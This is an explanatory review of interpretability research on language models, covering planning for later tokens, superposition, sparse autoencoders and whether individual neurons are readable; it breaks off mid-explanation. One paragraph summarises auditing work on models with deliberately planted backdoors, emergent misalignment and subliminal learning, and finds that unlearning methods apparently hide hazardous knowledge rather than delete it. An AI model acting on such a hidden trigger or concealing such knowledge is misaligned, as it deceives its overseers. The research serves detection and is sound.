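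### Preparing for later tokens

Because attention heads read from earlier positions, the loss on "all" in "So long and thanks for" also adjusts the computation at "thanks". If $\ell_j$ is the loss at position $j$ and $\theta_i$ stands for the weights as the model uses them at position $i$, the full gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \text{loss} = \sum_{i \le j} \nabla_{\theta_i}\, \ell_j$$

The terms with $i < j$ push the model to compute things at one position that help only with later predictions, even though each prediction is of just the next token.

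Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two ways an earlier position could come to hold information useful for later predictions. In pre-caching, the model computes something irrelevant to the current prediction because it will help with a later one. In the breadcrumbs explanation, the model computes only what helps now, which happens to be useful later too. To separate the two, they trained "myopic" models with the $i < j$ terms removed. Later positions in these models can still read earlier ones, but training never adjusts the earlier computation to improve later predictions.

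They first built a task where computing values in advance helps. Each position holds a random number $x$. The model usually has to return $x$, but with probability $p$ it must instead return the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten positions. Computing ten sines at once is hard for a small network, so it does better if it computes each sine in advance. The ordinary transformer did so even when $p$ was only 1%, and reached a loss of 0.096 on the paper's scale. The myopic transformer had a loss of 1.10, not much better than the 1.26 that comes from always answering zero.

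On ordinary text, by contrast, myopic training raised the loss only slightly. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters had a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training, while a version that couldn't use earlier positions at all had a loss of 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of context, which suggests that breadcrumbs explain most of how small models use context in ordinary text.

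The gap widened with size in the Pythia models, which ranged from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues conclude that pre-caching matters more in larger models. But this comparison is weaker than the GPT-2 one because the Pythia runs started from normally pretrained weights, so some of the gap may reflect the difficulty of adapting those weights to a new training rule.

More recent studies look for plans inside much larger models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes the best-known case, which Jack Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" was active before the model wrote that word, and changing the feature changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it.

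Hanna and Ameisen say a model is planning only if its internal representation of a future word causes it to produce both that word and a context that fits. They tested Qwen-3 models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". They found the relevant features using transcoders, networks trained to imitate an MLP layer with only a few features active at a time. The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in over 80% of the cases that needed it, while the two smallest models always chose "a". Setting the features for the planned word to zero made the correct "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five helped models that had got it wrong.

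This meets Hanna and Ameisen's definition, but it isn't evidence of pre-caching in Wu and colleagues' sense, because working out "accountant" helps predict the next token, "an", and even myopic training would reward that. Rhyming is a better test because the rhyme comes several words later, and the Qwen-3 models did much worse on it. The larger ones rhymed more than half the time, but they rarely chose the rest of the line to fit the rhyme.

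*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) reports a similar divide between information that is present in a model and information that the model uses. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, a simple linear classifier (a probe) could often predict a couplet's coming rhyme from the activations at the line break between its two lines. Ma and Rui then replaced those activations with ones from a couplet that had a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the completions switched to the other rhyme, and five attention heads accounted for about 90% of this effect. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the same replacement had almost no effect. Those models kept relying on the rhyming word at the end of the first line, even though the probe could often predict the rhyme from their activations at the line break.

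Studies with looser criteria find more planning. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports it in even the smallest models it covers, though in a weaker form. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that how far ahead models plan depends on the task, and that they encode later outputs when the task demands it, whether they were trained to predict one token or several. On ordinary text, Ma and Rui's probes did no better at eight tokens ahead than guessing from word frequencies. The probes were simple and trained on only 1,000 passages, so they could have missed something, but long-range preparation doesn't seem to be the norm.

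Even a little preparation for later words makes a model harder to interpret, because an activation at "thanks" may have little to do with predicting "for". To understand it, a researcher has to follow it to every later position that uses it. Wu and colleagues suggest that myopic models might be easier to understand for this reason. Making GPT-2 myopic would raise its loss by 0.12, and the increase would probably be larger in today's models.

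### Structure that appears before the loss is lowest

Training on one specific next token also makes it puzzling that language models group contexts by meaning. A long passage almost never occurs twice in the training data, so each long context comes with exactly one right answer. For classifiers trained this way, the theory of neural collapse predicts that the final representations will depend only on the answer. Examples with the same answer would end up at the same point, and different answers would end up equally far apart, however similar their inputs.

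Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, studied this with three artificial languages. In the simplest, an input such as "768, dark red, small circle" has the answer RED_CIRCLE, and the number only makes each input unique. There are two colors and four shapes, so there are eight possible answers. Under the loss, RED_CIRCLE is no more closely related to RED_SQUARE than to BLUE_STAR.

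After 30 passes through the data, the transformers had grouped the inputs by shared color and shape. By 10,000 passes, this grouping had weakened and the representations had moved toward the arrangement that neural collapse predicts. The largest models showed both stages most clearly, so a shortage of dimensions can't explain the early grouping. The same pattern appeared in two other languages. One used template sentences in which the classes of the subject and verb determine the object, and the other had nested phrases. In the nested language, some grouping by meaning survived to the end, especially in narrow models.

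A simplified model with no attention and only two weight matrices did the same thing. Zhao and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, its first training step moves the representations toward the grouping by meaning, while the lowest possible loss requires grouping them by answer. Intuitively, "dark red" and "light red" both occur with all the red answers, so training initially pushes their vectors in similar directions. Separating each answer from all the others helps only later in training.

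In these languages, then, readable structure comes from the path that training takes, and further optimization can erode it. Real language models are trained differently, so this result doesn't show that they lose their grasp of meaning if they train for too long. Developers typically show a model most text about once, whereas these transformers saw the same examples thousands of times. The transformers also made only one prediction per example, at the end, whereas a real model predicts every token. Some of those tokens follow short phrases that occur many times with different continuations, and the continuations that phrases share can lead the model to group contexts by meaning, whatever path training takes. Zhao and colleagues also found that the structure can remain visible in earlier layers after it has faded near the output.

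### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The later training stages that turn a pretrained model into a chatbot could build new circuits, but reusing existing ones is often a quicker way to improve the score.

Early experiments suggest that fine-tuned models reuse what they learned in pretraining. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Affect Your Model?* (2024), Jain, Kirk and colleagues found that fine-tuning rarely altered a model's underlying capabilities in artificial tasks. In *Fine-Tuned Network Relies on Generic Representation to Solve Unseen Cognitive Task*, Lin compared a fine-tuned GPT-2 with one trained from scratch on the same decision-making task. The fine-tuned model relied heavily on its pretrained representations, particularly in later layers, while the model trained from scratch developed different, more specialized mechanisms. So the circuits a network develops for a task can depend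 on what it learned first.

Shone and Dunlap reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (November 2026) that fine-tuning reuses the functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. They compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in its base version, so they did not have to match neurons between separate pretraining runs. They tested models with deliberately introduced flaws. Some had backdoors, which are behaviors switched on by a particular trigger. Others showed emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow bad behavior makes a model behave badly much more widely, or subliminal learning, where a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output.

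Reuse makes an auditor's job easier, because the auditor can look for familiar neurons that now respond differently. Shone and Dunlap used the comparison to find the neurons behind the trained behaviors, and built methods that detect such behaviors from the weights. They also found that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested, which are meant to delete hazardous knowledge, appear to hide it instead.

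The change made by fine-tuning can be easier to read than the network it modifies. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes running the base and fine-tuned models on the first few tokens of random text and subtracting one set of activations from the other. When researchers add this difference back while the model writes, the text resembles the fine-tuning data. The method works for training on a narrow subject, but there is less reason to expect such a clear signal from the broad training that turns a base model into a chatbot.

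In reinforcement learning, the model writes a response $y$, a grader gives it a reward $R$, and the simplest form of the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, R\, \nabla \log p(y)$$

This update is the ordinary next-token step when $R = 1$ and a human-written text replaces $y$. When the model generates $y$ itself, the update can only strengthen behavior that the model already produces at least occasionally, so it should begin by amplifying existing circuits. Long training could take the model much further from its starting point, and studies of narrow fine-tuning don't show how far.

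Reinforcement learning also changes the incentive to plan. In pretraining, the true text replaces the model's guess at every step, so a prediction never affects what comes next. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own response, so an early word that makes a good ending possible can earn a reward. Claude 3.5 Haiku and the Qwen-3 models in Hanna and Ameisen's main experiments had all been trained further after pretraining, so some of the planning that researchers found in them may not come from next-word prediction.

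## Superposition: more concepts than neurons

Next-word prediction rewards a model for learning a huge number of facts and skills, probably many more than it has neurons. If so, it can't give each one its own neuron, and some neurons have to respond to several. Researchers often find neurons like this. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) gives two examples from ResNet50, an image classifier that Dreyer and colleagues studied in 2024. One neuron responded strongly to lipstick and wild boars, and another responded to clock faces, combination locks and tall birds that walk on the ground.

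These neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several things that seem unrelated. Researchers observe polysemanticity, and a proposed cause is superposition, in which a network fits in extra features by letting their directions overlap slightly. A network can have either one without the other.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, point out that a rotation alone can make neurons polysemantic. As in the earlier example of French text and open brackets, each number then depends on both features, but the features stay at right angles, so they are not in superposition. Superposition can also occur in the residual stream, which has no neurons. Shi and colleagues therefore define it by feature directions. Features are in superposition if each direction overlaps with at least one other and a single decoder can still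 recover every feature's value to within a chosen error.

Distributed representation is a much older idea, and the term covers two different things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) illustrates both with 16 pictures, made from four shapes in four colors. A network could use 16 neurons, one per picture. It could instead use eight, one for each shape and one for each color, so that a red triangle and a red square share a neuron because both are red. Or it could number the pictures from 0 to 15 and use four neurons as binary digits. Two pictures would then share an active neuron only because of how they happened to be numbered.

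The eight-neuron code is distributed, since every picture activates two neurons, but each neuron has a plain meaning and nothing is in superposition. The neurons in the four-neuron code would look polysemantic, and their activations would be ambiguous if two pictures appeared at once. Superposition makes unrelated concepts overlap because there are too few neurons to keep them separate, whereas concepts overlap in an ordinary distributed representation because they have something in common.

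### A toy model with known features

Nobody has a list of the features in a real language model, so Elhage and colleagues built a small network and chose its features themselves. The input $x$ is a list of $n$ feature values. Each value is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into $m$ dimensions by computing $h = Wx$, and then tries to get the original values back:

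$$x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

ReLU is the bent function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Column $i$ of $W$, written $W_i$, is the direction that represents feature $i$. The reading for feature $j$ therefore contains its own value times $\|W_j\|^2$, plus $W_j \cdot W_i$ times the value of every other active feature, plus a bias $b_j$. Training minimizes the squared error, with each feature weighted by its importance $I_i$:

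$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues gave the network five features of different importance and only two dimensions. When all the features were always active, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four features in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

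The same network without the ReLU never stores more features than it has dimensions, however rare they are. Its loss behaves like

$$\sum_i I_i\,(1-\|W_i\|^2)^2 + \sum_{i \ne j} I_j\,(W_j \cdot W_i)^2$$

The first sum falls when the network represents more features, and the second rises when their directions overlap, which Elhage and colleagues call interference. In a linear network, the interference from an extra feature outweighs the benefit of representing it. With the ReLU, if only feature $i$ is active and at full strength, the interference from it becomes $\sum_{j \ne i} I_j\,\text{ReLU}(W_j \cdot W_i + b_j)^2$. Negative overlap then adds nothing to this sum, and a negative bias can also cancel a small positive overlap.

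### The pentagon, worked through

In this example, five arrows of length 1 are spaced 72 degrees apart. Neighboring arrows overlap by $\cos 72° = 0.31$, and arrows two steps apart overlap by $\cos 144° = -0.81$. The table shows the readings with a bias of −0.31, first when only feature 1 is active and then when features 1 and 3 are both active. Each active feature has a value of 1.

| Reading for | Only 1 active, before bias | After bias and ReLU | 1 and 3 active, before bias | After bias and ReLU |
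|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Feature 2 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Feature 3 | −0.81 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Feature 4 | −0.81 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Feature 5 | 0.31 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |

When feature 1 is active alone, the bias removes the false readings for features 2 and 5, and the ReLU removes the negative ones. The bias also lowers the correct reading from 1 to 0.69. Making the arrows about 20% longer and setting the bias to −0.45 returns the reading for feature 1 to 1, but a feature at half strength would then give a reading of 0.28 instead of 0.5.

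The code fails badly when features 1 and 3 are both active. Their arrows add up to a shorter arrow that points exactly along feature 2, so the network reads feature 2 as active and features 1 and 3 as inactive. Neighboring features do better. If features 1 and 2 are both active, each reads 1.00. If all five are equally active, their arrows cancel out and the network can't detect any of them.

Superposition is worthwhile only if features are rarely active at the same time. If each of five features is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, then none is active in 95.1% of cases, exactly one is active in 4.8%, and two or more are active together in about 0.1%. If each is active half the time, two or more are active together in 81% of cases.

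The gain can be large when features are rare. Suppose all five features are equally important and exactly one is active, at full strength. The pentagon with arrows of length 1 then has a squared error of about 0.10, whichever feature is active. A network that gives two features their own dimensions and drops the other three has an error of 0 when the active feature is one it kept and 1 when it is one it dropped, which averages 0.60.

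Large models have room for many more features than this, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Two random directions in a stream of 1,280 numbers typically overlap by only about 0.03. These small overlaps can still add up if many features are active at once, so how rare features are and how many appear together both matter.

How much of a feature can be recovered also depends on the decoder. Shi and colleagues consider two features that point in opposite directions along a single dimension, so the network stores only their difference. If each is active 1% of the time, a decoder with a ReLU recovers about 99% of each feature's variance, while no linear decoder can recover more than 50%. A researcher using a linear probe could therefore conclude that a feature is mostly missing even though the network's next layer can recover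 it well.

Elhage and colleagues compared the toy model with observations of real networks. The model predicts more polysemantic neurons where features are rarer. In the image classifier InceptionV1, polysemantic neurons become more common in later layers, which detect more specific things. Neurons in the first MLP layer of transformers are also often extremely polysemantic. Elhage and colleagues suggest that this layer may have to handle rare cases, such as distinguishing the English "die" from the same letters in German or Dutch. These observations give the model some support, but other causes could produce the same pattern, and in 2026 some researchers argued that neurons in trained networks mix concepts much less than superposition implies.

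### Computing with overlapping features

The pentagon only stores features and reads them back, while a language model also has to compute with them. To test whether superposition allows this, Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 hidden neurons to return the absolute values of 100 features. Since $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$, giving each feature its own two neurons would cover only 20 features. When features were always active, every neuron served a single feature. When they were active 1% of the time, some neurons still served a single feature while others were highly polysemantic, and at 0.1% all the neurons were highly polysemantic.

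They also worked out one of the tricks the network had learned. A neuron reads feature A with a weight of 2 and feature B with a weight of −½, and writes to A's output with a weight of ½ and to B's with a weight of 2. Each feature's input produces the right value at its own output, because 2 × ½ and ½ × 2 both equal 1. But while B adds a quarter of its value to A's output, A adds four times its value to B's. A second neuron therefore pushes B's output far below zero whenever A would interfere with it, and the final ReLU turns the negative result into zero.

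*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies how far this kind of sharing can go. Given $m$ features that are each present (1) or absent (0), the main task is to determine, for every pair, whether both are present. The obvious solution gives each pair its own neuron, which computes $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$. With 1,000 features, this takes 499,500 neurons.

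Their alternative connects each neuron to a random subset of the features, so that it responds when at least two of them are present. The average of all the neurons connected to both "French" and "question" then shows whether a text is a question in French. If it is, they all respond and the average is 1. If the text is in French and mentions wine but isn't a question, only the neurons also connected to "wine" wrongly respond. If that is one neuron in 20, the average is 0.05, which is easy to distinguish from 1.

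Hänni and colleagues proved that if only a fixed number of features are present at once, the number of neurons needed grows as a power of the logarithm of $m$, far more slowly than the number of pairs. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, their theorem for a single layer gives a width that grows roughly as $\sqrt{m}$ (the paper's abstract states a weaker bound, $m^{2/3}$). They also showed that a deep network can perform such steps in sequence if extra layers between them reduce the interference before it accumulates.

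These results hold as $m$ becomes very large, and they don't carry over directly to realistic sizes. The simplest version of the proof uses about $\log^8 m / \varepsilon^2$ neurons, where $\varepsilon$ is the allowed error. For 1,000 features, $\log^8 m$ alone is over five million, ten times as many neurons as the obvious solution needs. A trained network might need far fewer, but the proof doesn't show that it would. Hänni and colleagues also caution that features in real models may not be binary, and that many may not be rare.

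Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, calculated how many dimensions a vector storing many features needs so that separate units can read every pairwise combination of features from it. For a million features with 20 active at a time, their leading-order formulas give roughly 3,200 to 5,400 dimensions, depending on the units' thresholds and the standard of success. That is well within the size of large models' residual streams, but it covers only storing the features. Computing all the combinations would also require a separate readout unit for each of the half a trillion pairs.

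*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves lower limits on the size of a network that computes in superposition. According to *Compressed Computation* (2025), these results establish an exponential gap between the number of features an activation vector can store and the number of computations a network of the same size can carry out. If so, models should be under more pressure to share neurons than to share room in the residual stream.

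It's less clear how often training finds such solutions. Braun and colleagues (2025) described a small network that seemed to apply a ReLU to 100 features with just 50 neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2026) traces the network's advantage to a noisy residual connection that unintentionally mixed the inputs into the target answers. Without the mixing, the advantage disappeared.

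*Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) then removed the residual connection. When training minimized squared errors, the network handled half the features and ignored the rest. When it minimized errors raised to the fourth power, the network probably computed in superposition. With fourth powers, one large error adds much more to the loss than several small ones, so ignoring a feature raises the loss sharply. Whether a network computes in superposition may therefore depend on the loss, and language models use neither of these losses.

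### Too little room, or accidents of training

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, asked which features should share space when there isn't enough of it. They define the capacity of feature $i$ as the fraction of a dimension that it gets:

$$C_i = \frac{(W_i \cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

A feature with its own dimension has a capacity of 1, a feature in an opposite pair has ½, and a feature at a corner of the pentagon has ⅖. The capacities can't add up to more than the number of dimensions. In the best allocation, a little more capacity would reduce the loss by the same amount for every feature that shares dimensions. The most important features reach a capacity of 1 before their benefit from more capacity falls to that level, and the least important get none.

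In the model that Scherlis and colleagues solved exactly, a feature gets its own dimension if its importance is above a threshold $\lambda$, which depends on how crowded the network is. The network drops the feature if its importance is below $2\lambda/(k-1)$, where $k$ is the kurtosis of the feature's values. Between these limits, the feature shares dimensions with others. If a feature is active 10% of the time, with positive and negative values of the same size, then $k = 10$ and it shares when its importance is between $0.22\lambda$ and $\lambda$. If it is active 1% of the time, $k = 100$ and the lower limit falls to $0.02\lambda$. When $k$ is 3 or less, features never share dimensions.

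Victor Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that polysemantic neurons can appear even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own, so a shortage of dimensions is not the only cause. Random starting weights sometimes make one neuron the best initial match for two unrelated features, and training then strengthens both connections. Either regularization that encourages sparse activations or noise in the neurons can cause this. If each of 100 features is matched at random to one of 1,000 neurons, about five pairs of features will share a neuron.

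An earlier paper, *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), also found that a network's starting point affects how monosemantic (one feature per neuron) it becomes. Small networks that began training with negative biases ended up about as monosemantic as the best networks trained with a penalty on activations, and reached a comparable loss. So, at least in toy models, the same task can produce more or less monosemantic neurons with little difference in performance.

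Some neurons may appear polysemantic only because a word has several meanings. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that the inputs that activate a neuron for different concepts may all contain the same word. A neuron that responds to "bank" in texts about money and about rivers would count as mixing two concepts, though it may only be detecting the word. The paper finds that this distorts common measures of superposition.

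All of these causes could operate in the same model, but they need different remedies. A larger network could relieve a shortage of dimensions but would not necessarily prevent accidents of initialization.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If the features in a model really are overlapping directions that are rarely active together, a second network might be able to find them. A sparse autoencoder takes an activation vector $a$ and computes a much longer list of numbers $f$, most of them zero. It then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of directions $d_i$ from a learned dictionary:

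$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat a = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

In the classic version, training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the entries in $f$, often called latents:

$$\|a - \hat a\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The pentagon shows why the penalty helps. When only feature 2 is active, the activation is (0.31, 0.95). A dictionary that contains just the two axes can rebuild this perfectly, with entries of 0.31 and 0.95 and a penalty of $1.26\lambda$. A dictionary that contains the direction of feature 2 can rebuild it with a single entry of 1, for a penalty of $\lambda$. The reconstruction error is the same in both cases, so only the penalty favors the true direction. (Researchers fix the lengths of the dictionary directions. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the entries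 smaller.)

The penalty also makes every entry too small. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the best value for that single entry is 0.9, not 1. Later designs avoid this, for example by dropping the penalty and keeping only the $k$ largest entries.

In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons. They extracted over 4,000 features, including ones for Arabic script and DNA sequences, that were generally much easier to interpret than the neurons. In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When the researchers set it to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. That year, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16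 million latents on GPT-4.

### What sparse autoencoders miss

Even those large dictionaries left a lot unexplained. Templeton and colleagues' reconstructions missed up to 35% of the variance in the activations. When Gao and colleagues substituted their reconstructions for GPT-4's own activations, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute. The missing part, sometimes called dark matter, can't all be noise, because the model's predictions get worse without it.

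Theory also gives reasons to expect mistakes. When features 1 and 3 of the pentagon are both active, a single entry for feature 2 rebuilds the activation exactly, with a penalty of $0.62\lambda$. The correct description has two entries of 1 and a penalty of $2\lambda$, so the penalty favors the wrong description. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example without any penalty. The true values of three features are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, and the last two features point in opposite directions. The autoencoder returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the strongest feature looks weak and the third looks inactive.

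Cui and colleagues proved that for the shapes found in toy models, such as opposite pairs and polygons, the best possible reconstruction can still produce errors like these. They could guarantee full recovery only as features become extremely rare. Giving less weight to the more polysemantic dimensions improved the results in their experiments, but the autoencoder still learns to rebuild the activations without access to the true features.

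When features often occur together, the autoencoder may learn their combination as if it were a single feature, because this reduces the sparsity penalty. If two features at right angles are both active with a value of 1, the penalty is $2\lambda$ when each has its own latent, but only $1.41\lambda$ when one latent represents the combination. Researchers have documented several versions of this problem. In feature splitting, several latents divide up one feature. In absorption, a latent for words that start with S may fail to activate on "short" because a more specific latent for that word already covers it. In hedging, a latent mixes in parts of other features that tend to appear with its own.

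*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues that co-occurrence, rather than correlation, causes splitting and hedging. Two independent features that are each active half the time are uncorrelated, but they still appear together in a quarter of cases. The paper also shows that both problems can arise in small dictionaries, so using a smaller dictionary doesn't reliably prevent splitting.

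Some features, such as the circle of weekdays, aren't single directions. In 2024, Joshua Engels and colleagues found circles for days and months in several language models, and showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use them to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. If the seven days are spaced evenly around a circle, neighboring days are about 51 degrees apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.62. They share two dimensions because they are related, rather than because the model is short of space. A sparse autoencoder can give each day its own latent, but a list of seven latents doesn't show that Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday, and the circle is useful for arithmetic because it keeps the days in order.

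It can be hard to tell from the usual tests whether a dictionary has found what the model uses. In a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues, cited by Shi and colleagues, autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. Hänni and colleagues proved that even a layer with random weights contains readable versions of all the pairwise combinations of its inputs. Finding a concept in a model's activations is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it.

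Shi and colleagues rank claims about a feature by how much evidence they need. The claim that needs the least is that the activations contain some information about a property. Stronger claims are that the method has found the right direction and that changing this direction affects behavior as the explanation predicts. The strongest claim is that the explanation correctly predicts the results of new experiments. The Golden Gate Bridge experiment shows that one direction has a striking effect on behavior, but not that the dictionary as a whole describes how Claude works.

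By 2026, expectations for sparse autoencoders were lower than in 2024. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that simple linear probes were better at detecting harmful requests, and said it would give sparse autoencoder research lower priority. Shi and colleagues find that recovered features are useful for detecting concepts and changing behavior in particular settings. Related methods include transcoders and methods that split up the weights directly. Superposition causes problems for these methods too, because overlapping features create spurious connections between one another. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) consider these connections a central obstacle to understanding whole circuits. Nobody has yet produced a dictionary that provably lists all of a language model's features.

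### Overlap that carries meaning

Overlap between related concepts can help a model as well as cause interference. Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart argued in the 1980s that this overlap is one of the main advantages of distributed representations, because what a network learns about one concept automatically applies to similar ones. If a model represents wolves and dogs with similar vectors, learning that wolves have fur also makes it more likely to predict that dogs do.

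*Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) found evidence for this kind of overlap. Psychologists have long known that people's ratings of words on many scales, such as kind–cruel or soft–hard, mostly reduce to three dimensions, roughly how good, how strong and how active something is. Kozlowski and colleagues built a direction for each of 28 scales in the embedding tables of Gemma 3 models by averaging the differences between the embeddings of opposite words. They measured where 301 words fell along each direction. These positions correlated with human ratings at 0.3 to 0.7, and three dimensions captured 40% to 55% of the variation across the 28 scales.

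These models have over a thousand dimensions, so 28 directions could easily have been at right angles to each other. The directions overlap anyway, in much the same pattern as the human ratings. Removing the shared variation lowered the average correlation with human ratings by about 20%, which suggests that the overlap contains information about meaning.

The overlap also affects what the model does. Kozlowski and colleagues moved the vector for a word along one scale and asked the model to rate the word on the others. Moving "winter" toward "beautiful", for example, also made the model more likely to associate it with "kind" than with "cruel". Across the scales, the size of these side effects was proportional to the overlap between the two directions. Engineers who adjust one feature to control a model would therefore get side effects they could predict from the geometry but couldn't remove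 without distorting the concepts.

This is a good reason not to treat all overlap as a defect, but it isn't evidence against superposition. Superposition concerns features that are mostly unrelated and rarely appear together, and overlap between kindness and beauty can't explain a neuron that responds to both lipstick and wild boars. In the toy model, Elhage and colleagues found that features which tend to occur together end up at right angles when there is room and side by side when there isn't, while features that never occur together point in opposite directions. The toy network was trained only to copy its input, so having similar features share a direction couldn't improve its performance, though it might improve a language model's.

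Kozlowski and colleagues examined only the embedding table, where each vector belongs to a single token, and chose scales that people already treat as related. Their results don't show how much of the overlap among the far more numerous features in a model's later layers is meaningful.

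## Whether individual neurons can be read after all

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because they had concluded that a network's own neurons were too mixed to interpret. In 2026, several groups re-examined the neurons of large language models and found most of them much easier to describe than expected. If neurons are readable, researchers can study these existing parts of the model without training a second network or worrying about what its reconstructions miss.

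### Why researchers gave up on neurons

Early work on circuits was optimistic about reading individual neurons. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) treated individual neurons, and even individual weights, as worth serious study. They traced how curve detectors in an image classifier combine into a circle detector, and how detectors for eyes, snout, fur and tongue combine into a dog head detector.

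*Zoom In* also introduced superposition, using the example of a car detector in InceptionV1 that sends its signal to a group of neurons that seemed to detect dogs. Olah and Cammarata took this to mean that the network stored the car feature across unrelated neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. The neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars combined features that looked just as arbitrary together.

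Neurons in language models looked even harder to interpret. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI used language models to write explanations of neurons. By its most generous measure, about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable. The same year, Bricken and colleagues' *Towards Monosemanticity* scored the neurons of a one-layer model on a rubric that went up to 14. The median neuron got 0, which meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

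Low scores like these can result from poor tools as well as messy neurons. The debate in 2026 also conflates several questions that can have different answers: what makes a neuron fire, what it adds to the output, how many neurons matter for each token, and what counts as one concept.

### A second look at the car circuit

In October 2026, Cammarata withdrew his interpretation of the car example. He now works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability work and so has a commercial interest in networks being readable. According to his essay, no later neuron reads the combination of "dog" neurons that supposedly stored the car, and he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

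*推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese news report on the essay, explains how the mistake arose. Researchers had relied on feature visualization, in which an algorithm adjusts an image until a neuron responds as strongly as possible. The training photographs include so many cats and dogs that the generated images contained whiskers and fur even when the neuron responded to something else. Cammarata's team constrained the algorithm to follow the way real photographs activate the network, and also looked for images that suppress each neuron.

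With these tools, the cat-and-car neuron looks like a detector of V shapes. Pointed fox faces, jets of flame and the spray from a fireboat excite it, while round objects suppress it. The "dog" neurons respond to objects that face the camera and have matching left and right sides. Tracing gradients and cutting connections showed that the car signal passes through these neurons and on to the circuits that classify cars and dogs.

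This explanation is better than "cats and cars", mainly because it also accounts for what suppresses the neuron. But "V shape" is a loose category, and it's easy to find examples that fit it after the fact. Two reinterpreted cases also can't show how common arbitrary mixtures are.

A more general test is to give a network too few neurons, since superposition implies that unrelated features will then share them. Cammarata's team cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. According to 高, the ten neurons stayed readable but became broader. One neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles.

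That result is weaker evidence against superposition than it may seem, because the toy model predicts that features share neurons mainly when they are rarely active, and curves appear in almost every photograph. Cammarata's other test is more informative because it covers the later layers too. He trained versions of an improved InceptionV1 that differed in size by a factor of up to 300. In the small versions, one neuron responded to many kinds of car, while the large versions had separate neurons for specific kinds.

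Some networks are messy even on Cammarata's account. When he retrains InceptionV1 with its original architecture, the late layers are still confusing, which he attributes to flaws in the design. AlexNet's neurons also explain the network poorly. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that its principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, explain it better.

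### What makes a neuron fire

Many current language models, including the Llama and Qwen models in these studies, use neurons with two sets of input weights. The neuron multiplies two readings of the residual stream $x$:

$$a = \text{SiLU}(w^{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w^{\text{up}} \cdot x)$$

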